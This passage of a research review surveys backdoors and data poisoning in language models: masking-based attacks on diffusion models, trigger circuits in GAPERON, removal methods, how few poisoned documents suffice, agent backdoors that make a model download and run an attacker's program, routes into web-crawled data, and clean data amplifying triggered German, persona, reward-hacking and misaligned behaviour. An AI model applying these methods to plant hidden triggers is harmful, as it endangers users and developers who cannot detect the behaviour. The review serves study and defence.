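w(m) = \frac{\exp\!\left(\lambda\sum_{i\in S} m_i\right)}{\left(1-\kappa+\kappa e^{\lambda}\right)^{|S|}}
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1. Clean examples have no target positions, so their weight is always 1.

Zhai and colleagues proved that this weighting is equivalent to hiding the target words more often. The proof considers one target position at a time. Under ordinary masking, the position is hidden with probability $\kappa$ and visible with probability $1-\kappa$. Multiplying each by its share of the weight gives

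$$
\kappa_\lambda = \frac{\kappa e^{\lambda}}{1-\kappa+\kappa e^{\lambda}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
1-\kappa_\lambda = \frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa+\kappa e^{\lambda}}
$$

These add up to 1, so they are the probabilities of a new masking process. All other positions keep the rate $\kappa$. The average loss under the new process equals the weighted average under the old one, because the weight has simply moved into the probabilities. On the log-odds scale, the change is just an addition:

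$$
\ln\frac{\kappa_\lambda}{1-\kappa_\lambda} = \ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} + \lambda
$$

For example, with $\kappa=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the program hides each target word 73% of the time instead of 50%. It hides both tokens of a two-token name 53% of the time instead of 25%, and those are the cases in which the model most needs the trigger. Changing the masks gives the same average loss as weighting the examples, but it avoids the erratic updates that large weights on a few examples cause.

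The table gives attack success rates on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, at a poison rate of 10%.

| Target | Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data | BadDLM |
|---|---|---|
| A brand name in shopping advice | 38.5% | 91.2% |
| A toxic, negative tone | 42.4% | 94.5% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 48.4% | 91.8% |
| A planted piece of code | 52.4% | 94.8% |

The backdoored models scored 65.3% or 65.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 65.5% for the original. Like BadDiffusion, the attack requires control of the training program, because someone who only supplies data can't choose which words the program hides.

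These backdoors were also hard to remove. Fine-tuning on clean data for three times as many epochs as the attack lowered the success rates only slightly. Zhai and colleagues then tried BEEAR, a backdoor removal method for ordinary language models, assuming the defender knew the target. After 15 epochs, the success rates were still between 57.6% and 69.6%, and the knowledge score had fallen to between 54.9% and 57.8%.

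### Where the link sits

The GAPERON models are French and English language models with 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used these models in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to test whether a model forms separate circuits for a trigger or reuses existing ones.

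They looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Their method, activation patching, runs the model on a prompt with a fake trigger and replaces the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger. The head's score is the resulting change in the log probability of the first word $y$ of the French or German continuation:

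$$
\Delta = \ln p\!\left(y \mid x_{\text{fake}},\ a \leftarrow \bar a_{\text{real}}\right) - \ln p\!\left(y\mid x_{\text{fake}}\right)
$$

Here $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a_{\text{real}}$ is the average that replaces it. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing French or German contexts with English ones. They took the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

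The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, which means the two sets of ten heads had between three and six in common. The expected index for random sets is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language circuits instead of forming new ones. The overlap is strong evidence of reuse, but between four and seven of the top trigger heads were outside the language set, so some new circuits may also have formed. The causal evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French that it had become a default.

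Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. About ten attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to recognise French don't detect. The feed-forward block of the last layer turns it into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. So the trigger reuses the model's language components near the output, but a defender looking for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

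The trigger also usually worked when its words were reordered. The original phrase worked 98.9% of the time, four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, which reversed the words, worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and across words mostly stopped the change in behaviour. These results suggest that the model recognises each word separately, largely regardless of order.

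Detecting the trigger and producing the target also seem to be separate steps. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But switching off those in the attention and feed-forward parts rarely stopped the change of language, so a feature that helps detect a backdoor may not help remove it. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, gave much more control. In the best runs on the French trigger, removing them cut the rate of French output by 79 percentage points, and adding one to ordinary English prompts produced French 95% of the time.

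BadEngram shows that an attacker can also confine the link between trigger and output to a small set of parameters. Fogel and colleagues ran inputs containing the trigger through their small model and changed one part of the memory at a time.

| Change to the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Original values retrieved from the table | 0.15% |
| Gates closed over the trigger | 0.32% |
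| Backdoored memory outputs placed in the original model | 96.6% |

The backdoor thus needs the memory, and the memory's outputs are enough to produce the target in an otherwise clean model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an even smaller attack, Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

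These findings are compatible with the overlap in GAPERON. A few parameters can hold the switch while the rest of the model supplies the behaviour, such as French, or answers the model can already write but normally refuses to give. Fogel and colleagues allowed only the memory to change, so the link had to form there. GAPERON's training could change the whole model, so it is better evidence of where a link forms without that restriction. But it covers only one kind of target, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing machinery in the same way.

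### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a precise definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the backdoored model, $\theta'$ those of the repaired one, and $\tau(x)$ the prompt $x$ with the trigger added. The repair should achieve

$$
p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)
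$$

A repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and its other responses should stay the same. This definition rules out a repair that makes the model refuse every triggered prompt.

A defender who knows the trigger can train on examples that pair it with normal output, as in the BadT2I tests, so that the loss penalises the backdoor's output. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026) that removing a known backdoor can also remove unknown ones.

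The researchers tested eight backdoors on six models from the Qwen, Llama and GAPERON families. Two backdoors changed the output's language, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and the last two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The poison rate was 1% for each backdoor they added. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the success rates of the other triggers.

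In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the success rates unchanged, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Removing other backdoors barely affected the two that produce fixed sentences, although removing those two weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

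To explain the pattern, they compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. For prompts containing trigger $b$, let $d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ after training that removes $b$ itself, and let $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the change after training that removes a different backdoor, $b'$. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, adds up the differences:

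$$
\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\,d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)}\right|
$$

A small distance means that removing $b'$ changed the components by about as much as removing $b$ would have. The success rate of $b$ typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply. The average rank correlation between distance and remaining success was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.721 in the larger GAPERON model. Part of this correlation may come from pooling data from every stage of training, since both quantities start high in every run. The measure also requires a successful removal of $b$ for comparison, so it can help explain the transfer but can't find an unknown backdoor.

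All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore phrases of that form. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested more varied triggers, including places, network addresses, languages and a formal style. Their models were agents that use tools, and the targets were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. In each of 115 experiments, they took a model that already had a backdoor and added a second one with a known trigger. In a further set of runs, they trained the model to ignore the new trigger.

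Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of experiments. In the others, the old backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to activate the new target. The original attack never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, which supports the concern about Bouger and colleagues' similar triggers. But the second step also worked when the triggers were of different types. Training the model to ignore the new trigger and carry on with the user's task brought the old backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the new trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18 runs.

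The models sometimes retained the triggers. In the runs that taught refusal, they still detected the new trigger every time but no longer carried out the harmful action. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one repaired model that now behaved normally. This fits Antoun and colleagues' finding that detection and control are separate.

Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model had several. Adding a new one erased only about 36% of them. But then training the model to ignore the new trigger brought the old backdoors' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tests. Huang and colleagues could count the failures because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender who uses the method on a suspect model but doesn't know the original trigger can't measure what remains.

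## Poisoned web text: how a link survives later training

Someone who can only publish web pages has far less control than an attacker who trains the model. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on smaller, carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant. The attacker's pages can enter only the first stage, so the link between trigger and output has to form from a tiny share of the text and survive clean post-training.

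### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), tested how small that share can be. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using a computing budget well. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and random tokens. The target output was gibberish, which a model can produce by spreading its probability over many tokens after the trigger, without storing any particular string.

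They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss on a text of $K$ tokens:

$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p\left(X_k \mid X_{<k}\right)\right)
$$

Each model continued 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had clearly degraded. Text in which every token has a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100.

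With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The number of documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern is clearer with 500 documents than with 250. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, with 250 documents the smallest model's perplexity rose later than the larger models' and by only about 240, while theirs rose by roughly 400 to 520. With 500 documents, all four models ended between 355 and 460. Even these models imitated the random text only loosely, since choosing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 100,000.

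Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. Perplexity rose after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, so at a fixed model size, a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference.

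### The same pattern in fine-tuning

When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, mixing the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. They repeated this task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also trained to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. In the German task, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

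For the German task, they fitted the curve

$$
\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{m}}
$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset, $m$ is the number of poisoned examples and $b$ is about 0.9. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for $m$ gives

$$
m = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/b)}
$$

Because the double logarithm grows so slowly, $m$ rises by only about 17% when $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little.

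The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on other factors. In the German task, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training update) to a sixteenth raised it from 20 to 90. The number also seems to depend on the target. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make the open model Qwen3-4B secretly use a tool when a trigger appeared. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even with datasets so small that 750 examples would be nearly half the total. The clean data can matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports cases in which adding more clean data strengthened the poison's effect.

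### Which links survived clean training

Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and some of their tests suggest that later training can weaken such links. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. As a stand-in for safety training, they also took models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions paired with English answers. A hundred such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it to close to zero in a pretrained model.

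These examples train the model directly against the target output by teaching it to avoid German even when the prompt invites it. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* put less pressure on the model to change if it already answered trigger-free prompts well.

In the earlier *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that whether a backdoor survives later training depends on its target. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%, and then gave them clean post-training. The poisoned documents imitated chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the reply contained the target. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%. One that made the model repeat its prompt also survived, and worked better in larger models, but one that made the model comply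 with harmful requests did not survive.

That failure may have occurred because safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests. Or the models may never have learned the target properly. Their triggered answers often broke down into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

### Showing the rule or stating it

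*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that clean training is less likely to counteract. Its models are agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. When the trigger appears, the agent writes a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The target is fixed, so the model has to memorise the command and the address in it. The attacker can still change what happens later by replacing the program at that address.

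The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the design of the open Qwen3 family. Each was pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Clean post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on command-line tasks and general questions. Next came preference training, which taught the models to favour the safer of two answers, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

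The study compares two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's turn contains the trigger and the assistant's turn gives the command. A declaration looks like an ordinary technical document, such as a manual page or a note about a software change, and states in prose that the trigger calls for the command. Demonstrations show almost exactly what the agent should later do, whereas a model trained on declarations has to turn a stated association into an action when a user's request contains the trigger.

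There were also two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary string, any file path containing a certain company's name, which someone working there might type anyway. The other was a rare string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

The table gives the attack success rates for declarations after the final training stage, averaged over three training runs.

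| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Demonstrations were much less effective. The largest model produced the target within 32 attempts for only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare string.

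In the 32-attempt figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent writes the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is a better measure of the link's strength. With the largest model and the ordinary string, the agent wrote the command in about half of single attempts.

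The two measures also show that the backdoor works much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same success rate $q$, the chance of at least one success would be

$$
1-(1-q)^{32}
$$

For the middle-sized model, $q=0.109$ gives a predicted rate of 97.5%, but the measured rate was 51.9%. Differences between training runs explain part of the gap. The rest must come from differences between prompts, since about half the prompts never produced the command in 32 tries. An attacker targeting many users would benefit from the variety of their requests, so testing one prompt repeatedly can understate the risk.

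### What the controls leave open

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After post-training, they never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

The test of the ordinary string lacks an equally close control. Its prompts were requests to set up a computer or a service, which naturally call for downloading and running a program. Hu and colleagues removed such requests from the rare-string tasks because the requests alone might have triggered the backdoor. They did not report how often the poisoned models write the command when a set-up request contains an unrelated path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% comes from the company's name and how much from the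 kind of request.

Without the control, it is also unclear whether the ordinary string is a more effective trigger or the command fits that string's test prompts better. The ordinary-string backdoor did generalise to new paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate within 32 attempts was 92.0% for paths it had never seen and 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents.

### Why the behaviour appears after chat training

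In most cases, the backdoor barely showed before post-training. With declarations and the ordinary string, the middle-sized model produced the command within 32 attempts for 2.9% of prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 55.9%, even though the fine-tuning data contained no poison.

The chat format explains most of this. The test prompts contain special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue web text but hasn't learned to write a command after those markers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer a request with a command, and the association from pretraining can then influence which command it writes.

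The format wasn't always necessary. Before chat training, the largest model's success rate averaged 30.2% across three runs but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so one of the three models already produced the command for most prompts. Testing the other two before fine-tuning would mostly have missed a backdoor that became obvious afterward.

The later stages changed the rate little. For the largest model, it was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The preference data concerned harmful requests, whereas the backdoor acted on harmless ones.

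### Why declarations might work better

Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn a pattern of response from demonstrations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learn a belief from declarations and later act on it. Other experiments make this plausible. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German, without any examples of their answers. With many wordings of each description in the training data, the largest GPT-3 model did the described tasks 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for an untrained baseline. Repeating a single wording had no clear effect.

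Documents can also change a model's behaviour by describing that behaviour without stating it as a simple rule. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents describing the AI model Claude as prone to reward hacking, or scoring well by violating the intent of a task. Reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% in their largest model. But realistic post-training of another model almost entirely removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others, so behaviour learned from descriptions may not survive later training.

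In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, implants what they consider genuine beliefs. The agent study counted only commands, so its results don't show whether the model believed the documents or learned a simpler association. The declarations repeatedly place the trigger close to the exact command, and a model could learn that pairing without treating the rule as true.

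The declarations also came in more styles than the demonstrations (50 versus 20), and Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that varied wording can matter a great deal. A fairer test would use the same number of styles for both. It could also prompt the models to state the rule, to check whether the models that can state it are the ones that follow it.

### Does the link survive better in larger models?

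Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. In their main results, success does rise with model size. However, success rates with the ordinary string were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and they barely changed afterwards. If larger models do retain the link better, the difference must arise during supervised fine-tuning. It is hard to measure there because most of the models hardly showed the behaviour beforehand.

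Berglund and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their tests, even the smallest models could repeat the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. The smallest agent may likewise have stored the rule but failed to use it.

Other evidence suggests that model size does not have a strong effect. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, trained models on statements that conflicted with examples in the same data. In one experiment, the statements' effect was equivalent to raising the probability of the stated behaviour from 1% to 3%. In another, the effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. However, their data included examples of the opposite behaviour, while the agents' clean training data probably contained few or no examples involving the trigger.

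In the agent study's smaller experiments, success doesn't rise steadily with model size either. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, success within 32 attempts was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, each measured in a single run. The larger models also trained on more text, so their poison rates were lower. Even in the main experiment, the largest model's success rate with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three small models are weak evidence for that.

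The figure of 250 documents also does not carry over to this target. Poisoning with 250 declarations never worked at any model size or with either trigger tested. The main experiment used about 500,000 declarations. With 2,500 declarations, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model produced the command within 32 attempts for 1.4% of rare-string prompts, and its single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The gibberish attack had succeeded with fewer poisoned tokens, about 420,000.

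### Getting the text into the training data

All three pretraining studies put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. On the real web, a page first has to get through the developer's crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines text that attackers post in public discussion sections on other people's websites. It develops a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much of this text survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that such posts are a feasible route into pretraining data. Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting a page into the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

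Declarations are harder to filter than demonstrations because they read like ordinary technical writing and contain no chat markers. Hu and colleagues conclude that declarations leave little for a filter to detect. But every declaration repeats the same command and address, so a defender who counted such repetitions would notice 500,000 documents pointing to one obscure address, though a few thousand would be much easier to miss.

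The command is also visible when the agent tries to run it. Without knowing the trigger, a defender can require approval for downloads, allow only known commands or run the agent on an isolated machine. These checks would be less useful if the target were a subtle flaw in a program the agent writes. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web text can plant such a target as durably.

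## Homeopathic learning: how clean data can strengthen a link

In the poisoning experiments so far, extra clean data made little difference to a backdoor or gradually removed it. But in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues report that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone produced a strong backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly grow stronger with dilution. The main experiment builds on an earlier finding called subliminal learning.

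### How number lists can carry a preference

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A researcher gives one language model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then answers prompts unrelated to cats, such as requests to continue a list of numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on those answers and asks for its favourite animal. The student may now prefer cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model.

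Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They compute the teacher's vector as

$$
v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]
$$

where $h$ is the activation in the residual stream, $x$ is a prompt, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is the instruction that creates the trait and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. The vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student can lower its next-token loss on those numbers by learning a similar vector, and the preference for cats comes with it. Another model represents cats along a different direction, so the same numbers don't push it towards cats.

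When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the behaviour, so the vector explains much of the effect but perhaps not all. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal depends on the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Masking those tokens mostly stopped the transfer.

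### A backdoor that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to this procedure. Their teacher, the open model Qwen3-8B with an instruction to answer only in German, continued number lists for a user named Michael. The name is the trigger, and answering in German is a distributional target. A filter kept only lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contain no German words. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The student also started as Qwen3-8B.

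After training on 5,000 poisoned lists, the student never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt contained "Michael". When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, it answered in German for 72% of prompts containing that name and for none of the control prompts. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in three other tasks.

| Experiment | Trigger | Target | Poisoned data alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
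|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | The name Michael | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | A system prompt | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digit images | A white patch | The label 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

Adding clean lists also lengthens training, but the extra steps alone don't explain the German result. Training on only the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and using 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4%. A single pass through a larger dataset worked about as well as ten passes through a smaller one, so repeating lists wasn't necessary.

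The trigger was essential. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers.

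Another test varied the poison rate while keeping the total at 30,000 lists. The share of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data and fell to 0% when all the data was poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same 30% poison rate, so the height of the peak is less certain than the rise and fall.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

The bird experiment doesn't involve a teacher, so subliminal learning can't explain its result. In the poisoned examples, the prompt asks for a bird species and the response is an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, the response is a name from the same book that is still in use. The model becomes more likely to answer questions on unrelated topics, such as energy or medicine, as if it were the 19th century.

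Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones raised the persona rate to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it. These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that this judge had counted as successes in other Gemma runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. If the same share held here, the Gemma rate would be about 43%, still far above the rate on control prompts.

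The reward hacking experiment used inoculation prompting, which is meant to limit the spread of bad behaviour. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce the behaviour, then removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction. Here the instruction was to care only about passing the grading script, and the poisoned answers exploited how harmless tasks were scored. The test measured how many of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned.

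Every training set had 970 examples, so adding clean ones meant using fewer poisoned ones. With the instruction present, the student trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, while the student trained on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples did so 15.7% of the time. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%. The published rates come from the worst of five epochs, which inflates them slightly. But a student trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by the same method, so this selection can't account for the rise to 15.7%.

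General instruction data helped a little in this experiment, unlike in the other two. One such dataset gave a rate of 9.7%, while a set of school math problems gave 6.0%, no more than the poisoned data alone.

The digit experiment is the easiest to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, but only 9.8% of other digits with the patch, so it had mostly learned to link the digits 0 to 4 to the label 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that rule no longer fitted the data, and the classifier labelled 60.5% of other digits with the patch as 7.

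All these runs used the same number of training steps, so the classifier saw each poisoned picture about 38 times without the clean data and only eight times with it. Adding more of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

The student doesn't always need clean data to learn from the poison. When the poison was risky financial advice, the student became misaligned without any clean data. Adding a trigger and ordinary clean data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

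### The regression account

In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together. Training therefore can't determine which of them goes with the German trait. Clarke and colleagues model this with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. Let $\theta$ be the size of the trait in the poisoned answers, $b_{\text{task}}$ the part that the student attributes to the task, and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part that it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the fit minimises

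$$
n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2
$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalize changes in the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. They have the same effect as adding $a$ examples with only the task and $c$ examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

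At the minimum, the derivatives are zero, which gives

$$
c\,b_{\text{trig}} = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})
$$

Solving for the fraction of the trait that goes to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, gives

$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}
$$

The test questions contain the trigger but not the number task, so only $b_{\text{trig}}$ affects the answers. The account also assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The network represents a whole task more strongly than one name, so a smaller coefficient on the task is enough to fit the data.

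For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03, and the fit attributes 96% of the trait to the task. Adding 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples ($q=1$) heavily penalizes that attribution, because the task now appears thousands of times without the trait. $L$ rises to 0.63, and with 100,000 clean examples it reaches 0.76. It cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, or 0.77, however much clean data is added. Adding unrelated data ($q=0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03.

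Activation measurements from two students support this account. At one late layer, the instruction to answer in German moves the original model's activations by 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change its answers. In a student trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost perpendicular to the German direction.

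### What the regression leaves out

The constants are illustrative, so the formula explains the shapes of the curves, not the measured rates, and some of the shapes don't fit either. Without clean data, $L$ stays near zero for any number of poisoned examples, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were enough of them. Its peak success rate averaged 26% with 50,000 lists and reached 100% with 200,000. Poisoned data alone also worked with 30,000 lists when the researchers added the name after the teacher had written them. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two ways of adding the name.

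More data of both kinds should also raise $L$. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned only when the user was Michael. A mix of 4,743 of its poisoned lists and 95,257 clean ones produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, compared with 26% for a mix of 150,000 of each.

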